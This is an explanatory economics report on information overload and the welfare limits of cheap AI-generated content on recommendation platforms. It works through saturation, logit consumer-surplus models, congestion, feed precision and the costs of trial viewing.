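# Information overload and the limit on welfare gains from cheap AI-generated content on recommendation platforms

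## Scarce attention and three ways that extra content can stop helping

In everyday use, information overload means having more material to look at than anyone has time for. Economists who study recommendation platforms, the websites and apps that pick out videos, songs, books or images for their users, ask more narrowly how much better off consumers become when a platform adds one more item, and whether that amount can fall to zero or below. Generative AI, software that produces text, sound, images or video on request, has made the question pressing because it makes new items very cheap to produce but gives people no more time to watch, read or hear them.

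### How a content platform works

A platform's catalogue is all the creator uploads it holds, whether or not anyone has seen them. YouTube reports an average of over 20 million video uploads a day. Someone watching one minute of each video, for sixteen hours a day, would need about 57 years to get through one day's uploads.

A consumer sees the feed, the few items that the platform's recommender puts on the screen. Large recommenders usually rank the catalogue in two stages. Retrieval narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates, and ranking puts them in order. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval model that YouTube uses. The model predicts what a user will watch next from their watch history and present context, then finds matching videos in a collection of billions. Engineers train it on past clicks, weighted by a score they designed, though a click is only a proxy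 for what the video was worth to the person who clicked.

A new video has no clicks for the platform to learn from. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes the usual solution, trial viewing. The platform shows the video to perhaps a hundred people, then to about five hundred if it does better than similar items, and continues in widening rounds. The numbers are illustrative, and the account rests on the authors' experience in the industry rather than on platform documents. Under this system, users spend some of their time watching untested videos so that the platform can find out which ones are good.

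Free platforms sell consumers' attention to advertisers and share the revenue with creators. YouTube pays its partners 55% of net revenue from the ads on their long videos. For Shorts, its short-video format, YouTube pools the ad revenue each month and pays each creator 45% of the amount that matches their share of views. YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) puts the total paid to creators, artists and media companies at over $100 billion in four years. Music services pay from royalty pools, and book authors mostly earn per sale. Under all these schemes, it makes sense for creators to upload anything that will earn more than it cost to make, even if consumers would have been happier with the content it displaced.

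### Simon's argument

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of the problem in "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a talk published in 1971. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints long passages from it. Simon described how his neighbours bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female, and the neighbourhood soon had so many rabbits that lettuce became scarce. He argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to ration the attention available.

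The cost of producing information is therefore a poor guide to its cost to society, because the recipient bears most of that cost. Simon suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions, and Simon granted that the benefits might still exceed the cost. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another example from the same talk. A foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs bought much faster line printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and his officials could read any faster.

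Simon's remedy was a filter. In the passages that *Information and Attention* quotes, he says that an information system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. It can do this by storing information that people would otherwise have to receive, or by condensing it so that it takes less time to absorb. A recommender does both, taking in billions of videos and putting out a handful.

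The attention budget here is the fixed amount of time, or number of items, that a consumer can examine in a period. Attention is not always scarce. Falkinger (2005), in *Limited Attention as the Scarce Resource in an Information-rich Economy*, drew on experimental psychology to model when it becomes scarce. Let τ be the total volume of signals that reach a person. Below some threshold τ₀, the person takes in every signal fully. Above it, each signal gets only a fraction (τ₀/τ)^(1−β) of full attention, where β (0 ≤ β < 1) measures how far people can stretch their attention under load. If β is 0, they cannot stretch it at all, and the attention budget is strictly fixed.

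Consumers in Falkinger's model are better off in the economy where attention is scarce than in the one where it is plentiful, even though firms in the scarce-attention economy waste effort competing to be noticed. Scarce attention can therefore accompany real gains from abundance. Reading Simon's phrase to mean that abundance is harmful would go too far, because harm requires some further mechanism.

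### A listener with time for ten songs

Consumer surplus is the value consumers get from a product beyond the money they pay for it. A listener who would pay up to $15 a month for a music service that charges $11 has a surplus of $4. On a free service, the full value of listening is surplus. The marginal value of content is the change in consumer surplus when the catalogue grows by one item. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a person has no reason to consider when making a decision. Festré and Garrouste class spam as a negative externality. Spam costs the sender almost nothing but takes up the recipients' time.

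Suppose a listener has time for ten songs in an evening, and the catalogue grows from a thousand songs to a million.

Suppose that the recommender knows her taste perfectly and always plays her the ten songs she would like best, and that the worth of a song to her is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best ten songs out of N are then worth 10 − 55/(N + 1) on average, which is 9.945 for the catalogue of a thousand and 9.99995 for the catalogue of a million. Making the catalogue a thousand times larger improves her evening by about half of one per cent, and the marginal value of a song, roughly 55/N², falls by a factor of a million. This is saturation. Extra content adds almost nothing, but it does no harm, because her old ten songs are still there and the recommender will replace one only with something she likes better. The gains never turn negative, whatever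 the spread of quality, but they would die away more slowly if a rare song could be worth a hundred ordinary ones.

Real recommenders make mistakes, which greatly changes the effect of extra content. Suppose each song is either good or mediocre for this listener, and the recommender lets through 90% of the good songs and 10% of the mediocre ones, rates that Zou and Xu use for illustration. The feed shows ten songs picked at random from those that get through. Now suppose the catalogue grows from a thousand songs to a million, while the number of good ones grows only from 50 to 500.

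| | 1,000 songs | 1,000,000 songs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good songs in the catalogue | 50 | 500 |
| Good songs that get through | 45 | 450 |
| Mediocre songs that get through | 95 | 99,950 |
| Share of the feed that is good | 32% | 0.45% |

There are ten times as many good songs as before, but she now hears only one in roughly 22 evenings, down from about three an evening. The last row shows feed precision, the share of items in the feed that are worth the consumer's time. To keep it at 32%, the recommender would have to let through only about one in a thousand mediocre songs, instead of one in ten. This effect, in which extra content makes other content harder to find, is called congestion. It is an externality in the sense just given, because the harm falls on people other than the producer. Whoever uploads a mediocre song gains a small chance of being played, but makes it harder for the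 listener to find good songs and for the makers of those songs to be heard.

The table holds the recommender's accuracy constant, which may be too optimistic. Zou and Xu argue that accuracy itself falls as uploads rise, because trial viewing draws on the same fixed supply of attention. If users will accept εX trial views a day, each of which yields c bits of information about quality, then N new items get at most cεX/N bits apiece. When N grows tenfold, the platform can cut each item's trial audience to a tenth, but then chance starts to decide which items advance. Or it can keep the audiences the same size and show users more untested material, which would take up all of their viewing if it took up 10% before. In their simulation of a three-round system, the top round is almost entirely good content until uploads have tripled. The share of good content in that round falls to about 12% at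 ten times the original volume and about 0.1% at a hundred times.

These figures come from a toy model and were not fitted to data. When one setting was varied at a time, good content fell below half of the top round at volumes ranging from about three to forty times the baseline, so the simulation is better evidence that a limit exists than of where it lies. A flood of poor content also need not be permanent. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), a fall in quality makes audiences choosier, which makes effort worthwhile again, so under some conditions quality swings back and forth instead of collapsing. That model has identical consumers, identical providers and a market of fixed size.

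The remaining idea is overload, which occurs when a person chooses worse, or enjoys choosing less, because too much is put before them. Suppose the listener scrolls through a page of songs instead of getting a feed of ten, and the page lists thirty songs one week and three hundred the next, starting with the same thirty. She could stop after those thirty and lose nothing, and a perfectly rational listener who didn't want to bother with the rest would do so. If she instead ends up with a worse ten, or enjoys the same ten less, she suffers from overload. Choice experiments have given mixed results on whether people are really like this. Simon thought that people who grew up when books were scarce were badly adapted to a world of photocopiers and could hardly throw a bound volume away. But he also trusted them to protect themselves with simple rules, such as his father's advice never to sign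 anything in front of a salesman.

Only congestion and overload make abundance harmful, and they need different remedies. Suppose the platform deletes the 999,000 added songs. If the catalogue was merely saturated, the listener loses too little value to notice. If it was congested, her next ten songs get better, even though 450 good songs are gone. The deletion doesn't reduce overload if she sees ten songs either way, because overload depends on how much she is shown, not on the size of the catalogue. A shorter page would reduce it. The two harms can also reinforce each other, since a listener whose recommendations have got worse may scroll through long lists to find something decent.

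Writers on AI content often conflate these ideas. For example, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) includes a quantity called information pollution, which rises with the volume of AI content. The paper introduces the problem with research on mental fatigue and bad decisions, which is evidence of overload, but its model represents the harm as higher search costs, which is congestion. Evidence of overload does not show that congestion occurs, or vice versa.

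### What generative AI changes

The amount of content was growing long before generative AI, but the skill and time needed to make it kept most people out. Zou and Xu report that a five-minute animated science video used to take their team five days. Since the autumn of 2026, the team has used an AI model to write the program that draws each frame, and has made three to five such videos in a day, with a person checking every one. Without the checks they could make twenty a day, about a hundred times the old rate. These figures are one team's account of one kind of video. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models the extreme case of this trend, in which human-made content has a positive cost and AI content costs nothing.

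When an upload costs almost nothing, almost any expected income justifies it. An AI producer (a person or firm that supplies content made wholly or largely with generative AI) can profit from songs that hardly anyone plays, provided there are enough of them. Attention cannot grow nearly as much as the supply of content. People may give up some sleep or television for their feeds, but nobody can watch a hundred times more than before.

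Supply has already responded. New book releases have roughly tripled, and more than a million YouTube channels a day were using the company's AI creation tools in December 2025. The music service Deezer, which runs software to detect AI tracks, reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At three minutes a track, that is about six months of continuous music each day. By October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks since launching the software, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

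Those AI tracks attract only 1 to 3% of listening on Deezer, but Deezer removes every one it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it judged up to 85% of the streams they received in 2025 to be fraudulent. So we cannot infer from the low share that listeners have no use for the tracks or are not harmed by them. Most listeners could not identify the tracks by ear either. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. If the recommender treated AI tracks like any others, listeners' gain or loss would depend on how well it could sort them.

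## Saturation: why more content never hurts when sorting is free

If a recommender sorted perfectly, no amount of extra content would hurt consumers, because their old favourites would still be there. This assumes that consumers can ignore what they dislike, which economists call free disposal, and that finding the best items in the catalogue takes no money or attention. How fast the gains from extra content shrink varies enormously with what one assumes about quality and taste.

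### The best of n items

Suppose a consumer has time for one item, and each item's worth to her is again a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n items is worth less than x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected worth of the best item is therefore the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). On average, a single item is worth 0.5, the best of 9 is worth 0.9, and the best of 99 is worth 0.99.

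One more item adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). This is the chance that the new item is better than every existing one, 1/(n + 1), times the average margin when it is, 1/(n + 2). Both factors shrink as the catalogue grows, so the marginal value falls roughly as 1/n².

Most consumers have room for more than one item. On average, n random values cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the j-th best item has an expected worth of 1 − j/(n + 1). Adding up the best k gives

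k − k(k + 1)/(2(n + 1)).

With k = 10 this is 10 − 55/(n + 1), the formula behind the earlier example of a listener with time for ten songs. A larger attention budget delays saturation. In a large catalogue, an extra song is worth almost four times as much to someone with twenty slots as to someone with ten, because it is twice as likely to get in and displaces a lower-ranked song.

These gains die away so quickly partly because no item can be worth more than 1. Other distributions have no ceiling:

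| How worth varies across items | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, with minimum 1 and exponent 2 | 56 | 1,772 |

In the exponential case, every doubling of a large catalogue adds about 0.69 to the quality of the best item. In the Pareto case, where items at least twice as good are a quarter as common, the quality of the best item grows with the square root of n, so a catalogue a thousand times larger has a best item about 32 times better. Each additional item still adds less than the one before, but the decline is so slow that saturation may never matter in practice. We can't tell from sales figures which case is realistic, because a song that outsells another a thousand to one may be only slightly better to each person who bought it.

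### The logit surplus formula

The discussion so far applies even if everyone has the same taste, but studies of real markets need to allow for differences between people, and many use a logit model to do so. In this model, consumer i gets utility δⱼ + εᵢⱼ from item j. δⱼ is the item's average appeal, which economists call its quality. εᵢⱼ is the consumer's personal liking for the item, drawn at random and separately for each pair of consumer and item, from a distribution with a long upper tail. Each consumer picks the option that gives her the most utility. Her options include picking nothing, an "outside option" whose average appeal is set at zero.

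The average utility of people's favourites then takes a simple form. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, use it to set out how an influx of AI-written books could affect readers:

consumer surplus per person ∝ ln(1 + Σ exp(δⱼ)).

The 1 stands for the outside option, since exp(0) = 1. Each item contributes exp(δⱼ), and consumers choose items in proportion to these contributions, so an item whose δ is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the audience. The logarithm produces the diminishing returns. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* convert the result into money by dividing it by the marginal utility of income, the extra utility a consumer gets from one more dollar. The slides also include an unknown constant, which cancels when comparing two catalogues.

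Here is the formula worked for catalogues of equally good items, at two levels of quality:

| Items in the catalogue | Surplus if every δ = 0 | Surplus if every δ = −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 7.60 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.374 |

In the middle column (δ = 0), doubling the catalogue from 1,000 items raises surplus by 10%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 33%. In the right-hand column (δ = −10), doubling the catalogue nearly doubles surplus. The gains differ because all but one consumer in 1,001 already find something among the first 1,000 items when δ = 0, while only about 4% do when δ = −10. So we can't judge how close a market is to saturation from the number of items alone.

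The formula also implies that if a share s of consumers choose a new item, that item has added −ln(1 − s) to surplus. For small s this is almost exactly s, so the item's value is roughly its market share. For a given share, the measured benefit is the same even if the item took nearly all of its audience from other producers, which economists call business stealing.

### What the formula rules out

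Since exp(δ) is positive for every δ, adding an item always increases the sum. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge in a footnote to the January 2026 version of their paper that any increase in the number of products raises the value of the choice set, though only slightly if the added products are poor.

A researcher can estimate what AI books were worth by computing surplus with and without them and taking the difference. The result may be large or close to zero, but it cannot be negative, because the method holds the δ of every other book fixed and so assumes there is no congestion.

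Suppose a good novel loses half its readers because AI books have pushed it down the search results. Researchers infer δ from sales. In the plain logit model, a book's δ is the log of its market share minus the log of the share of people who chose nothing. The novel's δ therefore falls with its sales, as if the book had become worse. Removing the AI books from the sum does not restore the novel's old δ, so the calculation counts the readers the AI books gained but misses what readers lost by not finding the novel. Researchers would have to look for that loss separately, for instance by checking whether sales of human-written books fell as AI books arrived.

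"Quality" is also a slightly misleading word when it is inferred from sales. Reimers and Waldfogel define it as whatever induces people to buy books, which could include a good position on the screen. They have since replaced "quality" with "usage" in the paper's title.

For their actual estimates they use a nested logit, which allows for the fact that some people like books in general more than others do. In this version,

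consumer surplus per person ∝ ln(1 + (Σ exp(δⱼ/(1 − σ)))^(1−σ)),

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the items substitute for one another. At σ = 0 this is the plain formula. As σ approaches 1, only the best item counts. If every δ is 0, going from 1,000 items to 2,000 adds 0.69 to surplus at σ = 0 but 0.38 at σ = 0.443, the value that Reimers and Waldfogel use for books. The nested version saturates sooner, but it cannot fall either.

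Another criticism of these models is that they saturate too late. They give every new item a fresh set of personal likings, so someone always happens to love it. Ackerberg and Rysman (2005), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models*, argue that logit and nested logit models place very strong restrictions on how the space of product characteristics changes as products are added, and show in simulations that this can bias estimates of the added products' value. Taken literally, the middle column of the table would apply even to copies of one song, so 10,000 copies would be worth a third more than 1,000.

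*The Pure Characteristics Demand Model* (Berry and Pakes, 2007) develops an alternative to the logit model in which consumers care about a finite set of characteristics and have no separate taste for each product. An exact copy sold at the same price then adds nothing for any consumer, and a near-copy adds almost nothing. The choice between the two models matters most for content that closely imitates what already exists. If much AI content is of this kind, a logit model will overstate its value even when users have no trouble finding what they want.

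### Why unpredictable quality makes entry valuable

The older case for abundance was about access to existing products. A bookshop has limited shelves and stocks the titles that sell best, while an online shop can also list the "long tail" of titles that sell a few copies each. In 2000, Amazon listed more than 23 times as many titles as a typical Barnes & Noble superstore. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated that this extra variety was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to book buyers that year, seven to ten times as much as they gained from stronger competition and lower prices.

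The estimate may not carry over to other markets. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) made a similar calculation for American digital music in 2011 and found that all tracks outside the 100,000 most popular were worth only $86.4 million. These less popular tracks made up less than 5% of sales, whereas titles outside the top 100,000 had made up about 40% of book sales. They also cite Quan and Williams's objection that local shops choose their stock to suit local tastes, so ignoring this overstates how much the shops' customers were missing.

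Aguiar and Waldfogel were mainly interested in products that would not otherwise have existed. When it becomes cheaper to release a song, record labels release songs they would previously have turned down. Labels are bad at forecasting which songs will succeed, so some of these become hits, and each extra release is another chance at one. If labels could foresee how each song would do, every added song would be worse than the worst one already on sale, and the additions would have little value, as in the long-tail argument.

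The best-of-n formula shows how much the gain from more content can depend on producers' foresight. In one example, labels can afford to release 333 of 999 possible songs, and a listener has time for ten. If the labels have perfect foresight, they release the best 333. When costs fall and the other 666 come out, she gains nothing, because her ten favourites were already on sale. If the labels have no foresight, they release 333 at random, and her best ten are worth 9.835 on average. Once all 999 are out, her best ten are worth 9.945 on average.

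Real labels are somewhere in between. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated a nested logit model from track sales in 17 countries, then forecast the appeal of each new American song from information such as the artist's past sales and the label. Their forecasts explained about 32% of the variation in the songs' actual appeal. The number of new music products had tripled between 2000 and 2008, so they asked what listeners would have lost if only a third of the songs released in 2011 had come out. Dropping the two-thirds with the worst forecasts would have cost consumers $10.09 million, about twenty times the $0.51 million they would have lost without the two-thirds that actually did worst.

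That ratio of nearly twenty hardly changes with σ, but it is sensitive to how well labels can forecast. When the researchers added an artificial predictor that raised their model's accuracy from 32% to 43%, the ratio dropped to about 7.6. Labels probably know things about their artists that no dataset contains, so the true ratio may well be lower than twenty. The dollar amounts are also tiny compared with the $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music that year. One would expect this in a market well on the way to saturation, because listeners still had more than two million other tracks to choose from.

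Aguiar and Waldfogel say that the welfare society gets from music should be net of the cost of discovering it, and that this cost would be expected to rise with the number of releases, but their measure of welfare subtracts only the cost of bringing songs to market. They defend this by citing earlier research in which new artists and independent labels had taken a growing share of the best-sellers, which suggests that listeners were still finding good songs among the new ones. That is reasonable evidence that listeners could cope with a tripling of human-made music, but much weaker evidence that they could cope with a flood of nearly free AI tracks.

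### More items of lower average quality

An AI producer may also draw from a worse distribution of quality. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with two hypothetical pools of products. The old pool is 200,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the new pool is 1,000,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Products in the new pool are worse on average and at any given percentile, but there are five times as many chances of getting a good one.

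Their figure shows the 200th-best product as better in the new pool. With the parameters they give, it is in fact slightly worse. The quality to expect at rank r is the level that r products exceed on average, which can be read off the normal distribution:

| Rank | Old pool | New pool | Both pools together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.89 | 3.76 | 3.99 |
| 200 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| 735 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.89 |
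| 10,000 | 1.64 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The old pool has the better product at each rank down to about 735, and the new pool does after that. This happens because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. A drop of 0.5 in the mean makes products of quality 1 or higher about 2.4 times rarer and those of quality 3 or higher nearly six times rarer. Having five times as many draws more than makes up for the first loss but not for the second. The new pool would need to be about nine times the old pool's size to match it at rank 10.

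Which pool is better for consumers depends on how much their tastes differ. If everyone agrees on quality and has time for ten items, the old pool is better, because only the top ten matter. In the plain logit model the new pool is better, with a surplus of about 13.8 against 12.7. Most of the value in that model comes from the middle of the catalogue, because even a middling product is some people's favourite. About half of the old pool's sum comes from products ranked below roughly 31,700, and less than 5% comes from the top 735. In the nested logit, the old pool becomes better once σ exceeds roughly 0.7. Reimers and Waldfogel use a σ of 0.443 for books, and Aguiar and Waldfogel use 0.751 for music, so the same worsening of quality could count as a gain for books and a loss for music.

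The results above assume that the new pool replaces the old one. If it is added to the old one instead, the loss at the top disappears, as the last column of the table shows. The 200th-best product in the combined pool has a quality of 3.26, higher than in either pool alone, and about 87 of the top 200 come from the new pool. Whatever the random draw, adding products cannot lower the quality at any rank, because every old product is still there. So under free sorting, AI content can harm consumers only if it drives out other content, for example by leaving human creators with too little income to continue.

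Without free sorting, the combined pool looks much less attractive. It has about 1,470 products of quality 2.68 or higher, twice the old pool's 735, but it has six times as many products overall, so someone picking at random would find one of that quality a third as often.

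## Congestion: how poor content crowds out good content in search and feeds

A falling share of good items harms consumers only when they have to look through items themselves, or when they depend on a recommender that makes mistakes and uses some of their viewing time to test which uploads are good.

### Searching without a recommender

Call the share of good items in the catalogue h. A random item is poor with probability 1 − h, so a consumer who inspects k random items finds at least one good one with probability

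1 − (1 − h)ᵏ.

If "good" means a quality of 2.68 or higher, h is 0.37% in Reimers and Waldfogel's old pool, and a hundred inspections turn up at least one good item 31% of the time. In the combined pool, h is 0.12% and the chance falls to 12%. If the catalogue grew tenfold with the same h, her chances would stay the same.

Inspecting items also takes time. Suppose a share h of items is good, a user values a good item at v and the time each inspection takes at s, and she stops at the first good item. In a large catalogue she needs 1/h inspections on average, so her expected gain is v − s/h. Once h falls below s/v, this gain is negative and she doesn't search. *Quality Uncertainty and Search* (2023) surveys models of this kind, in which a product suits each consumer with a fixed probability. Some models of AI entry build on them.

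Chen and Zhang (2016), in *Entry and Welfare in Search Markets*, let sellers decide whether to enter. A seller's quality is the probability that its product suits a given consumer. The seller knows this probability, but the consumer has to inspect the product to find out whether it suits her. With n sellers of average quality h, their expression for consumer surplus simplifies to

[1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] × (v − s/h),

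where v is now the average value of a match after paying for it. An extra seller of below-average quality raises the first factor, because there is one more chance of a match, and lowers the second, because each inspection is less likely to succeed. Here is the formula worked for four invented markets, with s at 2% of v:

| Sellers | Average quality | Expected number of matches | Chance of finding one | Surplus as a share of v |
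| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 92% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | almost 100% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 25 | almost 100% | 0.20 |

Every row has more products that suit the consumer than the row above, but she is best off in the second row. Her chance of finding a match soon nears 100%, while the effort of finding one keeps growing. Chen and Zhang prove that consumer welfare in their model first rises and then falls as entry gets cheaper. Prices don't cause the fall, since every seller charges the monopoly price however many there are. The harm depends on quality being hidden. If consumers could see quality in advance, they would inspect the best sellers first, and the poor sellers would not hurt them.

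Chen and Zhang also assume a fixed pool of potential sellers, which limits the damage. If quality in the pool were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average could not fall below 0.5 even if everyone entered. Generative AI enlarges the pool itself, so h can fall much further. Ershov looks for both effects of entry in a real market, the one for mobile apps.

The gains from adding products can be limited even when no product is poor. *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* (Kuksov and Villas-Boas, 2009) models a firm that spaces n products evenly along a line of tastes from 0 to 1. A consumer loses t times the distance between her ideal product and the one she picks, plus s for each product she inspects. She knows how many products there are but not which is which, and she may also pick at random or leave. With t = 1 and s = 0.04, the average loss is 0.25 with one product, 0.163 with two,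 0.148 with three and 0.223 with infinitely many. Rejecting one product narrows down what the others can be when there are three, but hardly at all when there are thousands. Consumers who expect to lose more than a product is worth to them buy nothing.

The best number of products is roughly √(t/(2s) − 1), which is about 3 here and about 71 if an inspection costs 0.0001. People with mainstream tastes do best with fewer products, and people with unusual tastes do best with more. Kuksov and Villas-Boas call the effect information overload, but it counts as congestion in this report because their consumers are perfectly rational and suffer only from the cost of searching.

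This result is weak evidence for a limit on content platforms, because it depends on a firm choosing its product range to cover the spread of tastes. If the products' positions are independent, as is roughly true of uploads from thousands of unconnected creators, adding more never hurts and the best number is infinite.

Nocke and Rey (2023), in *Consumer Search, Steering and Choice Overload*, assume that a firm stocks its most popular products first, so a longer range has a lower average popularity. Suppose a shop sells three products that suit 50%, 40% and 30% of its customers, and adds a fourth that suits 10%. If customers see the products in random order, those who keep looking find a match 81% of the time instead of 79%, but need 2.4 inspections on average instead of 2.0. Fewer people start searching, because it is now worthwhile only if the effort of an inspection is less than 34% of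 the value of a match, down from 40%. If the shop showed its products in order of popularity, the fourth would come last and would not discourage anyone from starting.

The shop may still prefer a noisy order. If the order is perfect, customers who reject the best products know that the rest are worse, and many give up. If it is random, each failure makes the remaining products look more promising, so the customers who do start keep going until they find a match. This can bring the shop more sales, although its customers would be better off with the perfect order. So we can't assume that a platform will sort as well as it can.

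### Feed precision

A recommender does most of the searching for the consumer. Suppose the catalogue has H items that are good for her and L that are poor, and the recommender lets through a share a of the good items and a share b of the poor ones. If the feed is a random selection of what gets through, then

feed precision = aH/(aH + bL).

The odds that an item in the feed is good are therefore (a/b) × (H/L). H/L is the odds for an item picked at random from the catalogue, and the recommender multiplies these odds by a/b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it improves them ninefold, whatever the quality of the catalogue. If the amount of poor content grows tenfold while the amount of good content stays the same, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even when the test is accurate.

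The table below keeps H at 1,000 and lets L grow:

| Poor items | Precision with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | b needed for 90% precision | Good items that pass if the platform raises the bar instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 47% | 0.01 | about 510 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 0.001 | about 155 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.0001 | about 23 |

A feed of ten items contains nine good ones in the first row and an average of fewer than one in the third, where 42% of feeds have none. To hold precision at 90% without losing good items, b must fall by the same factor that L grows.

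Real recommenders usually score items and show the highest scorers, so a platform can respond to a flood of content by raising the cut-off. The last column allows for this. I assume that the scores of good and poor items follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the original pass rates. The platform moves only the cut-off and doesn't get better at telling good items from poor ones.

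Precision stays at 90%, but fewer and fewer good items get through. Someone who watches ten items a day may not mind, provided the items that get through suit her as well as the others would have. The makers of the other 977 good items in the bottom row lose their audience. Congestion can thus reduce variety even when most of the items in a feed are still good.

Raising the cut-off works in this example because the highest scores nearly always belong to good items. Suppose instead that 1% of poor items look exactly like good ones until somebody watches them. With 100,000 poor items, there are as many imitations as good items, and no cut-off can raise precision above 50%. With a million poor items, precision cannot exceed 9%.

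New content lowers precision only if good items make up a smaller share of what gets through from the new batch than from the existing catalogue. Suppose 10,000 items, of which 100 are good, are added to the catalogue in the first row of the table. At the old pass rates, 90 good and 990 poor items get through from the batch, and precision drops from 90% to 48% even though the listener has more good items available than before. Precision would have stayed at 90% if the batch had been half good and half poor, like the old catalogue, or if the recommender had let through only 0.1% of the batch's poor items.

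So new items harm consumers only if they are worse on average and the recommender cannot separate them from the rest. If a platform can recognise the whole batch, it can leave it out, as Deezer does with the AI tracks it detects. This restores consumers' old feed but also excludes the 100 good items in the batch.

*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* suggests why H might stay fixed while L grows. In one of its equilibria, all viewers are selective. If each viewer also watches a fixed number of items, the model's formula implies that the number of high-effort items equals the total payment for views divided by the cost of making one. Extra low-effort producers don't change that number, because they add neither viewers nor money. AI that made good content cheaper would raise it, so the assumption of a fixed H is too pessimistic wherever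 AI helps skilled creators as much as it helps spammers.

### Testing new items uses up views

Zou and Xu argue that trial viewing, the usual solution to the cold-start problem, becomes less reliable as uploads rise. Suppose 10% of viewers like a good item and 5% like a poor one. The platform has 100 million views a day, sets aside one million of them for testing, and promotes any item that at least 7.5% of its test viewers like.

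| Uploads a day | Test views each | Good items promoted | Poor items promoted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 79% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 65% | 40% |

A large increase in poor uploads therefore lowers precision in two ways, by raising both L and b. The platform could keep b down by giving every item a thousand test views, but at 100,000 uploads a day that would use all 100 million daily views.

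The platform uses these test views even on items that it then ranks low. If each of a hundred test viewers watches a video for fifteen seconds, the upload has taken 25 minutes of viewers' time, which may be longer than it took to make. The number of test views needed to find a good item also depends on how rare good items are. At a hundred test views per upload, finding one good item takes 1,000 test views on average if one upload in ten is good, and 100,000 if one in a thousand is.

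Published experiments suggest that testing new content has so far caused little loss of engagement. The system in *Online Matching* (2023) used 1 to 2% of traffic to test up to about a million fresh videos that had passed filters for minimum standards. The value of the videos it discovered far outweighed the engagement it lost.

In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) report a month-long experiment at Google on a platform with billions of users. They reserved one slot for items that were new or had few positive interactions. To measure the effect on the catalogue as well as on viewers, they gave the treatment and control groups separate sets of items. Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, while 7.2% more items reached a thousand impressions a day and time spent on small providers' content rose by 5.5%. More of the new items also later succeeded outside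 the reserved slot. These benefits justify the small drop in total time if time spent is a fair measure of what viewers gain, but it may not be.

Creators in the treatment group also uploaded more, and the increase grew during the month. This helps a platform that is short of content, but the same incentive could attract a flood of uploads. If a thousand views earn a dollar, a guaranteed hundred test views earn ten cents, which is too little to pay for a human-made video but perhaps enough for an automated one. *Incentivizing high-quality user-generated content* models the extreme case, in which exposure doesn't depend on quality, and predicts a flood of low-quality contributions.

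*Learning and incentives in user-generated content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2013) studies a platform that learns about the quality of contributions while contributors anticipate how it will learn. Contributors want views, and they choose whether to take part and how much effort to put into quality. Under a standard learning rule, the platform shows every contribution once, then always shows the one with the highest sum of estimated quality and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as that contribution gets more views.

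The outcome depends on the number of viewers per potential contributor (Ghosh 2013, *Incentives in Crowdsourcing*). If viewers grow sufficiently faster than contributors, quality approaches the highest possible level. If the number of viewers per contributor stays bounded, no contributor's production cost exceeds that of the worst possible contribution by more than the value of one view. With so little evidence about each item, the uncertainty bonus far outweighs the quality estimates, so views spread almost evenly and extra effort brings almost no extra views. Cheap AI production pushes a platform towards this second outcome because it multiplies potential contributors without adding viewers.

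Ghosh and Hummel propose testing only a random subset of contributions, at most √T of them for T viewers. With a million viewers, the platform would test at most a thousand contributions, however many people upload.

In their model everyone contributes at once. Liu and Ho, in *Incentivizing High Quality User Contributions*, let contributors arrive one after another and found a similar problem, the "curse of exploration". A standard learning rule has to show each new contribution a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of viewers. On a large enough platform, these test views alone make contributing worthwhile, whatever the quality. Liu and Ho also propose dropping some new contributions at random, even though this loses some good ones. These theorems describe what happens as the number of viewers grows without limit, so we cannot use them to work out the volume at which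 a real platform would have this problem.

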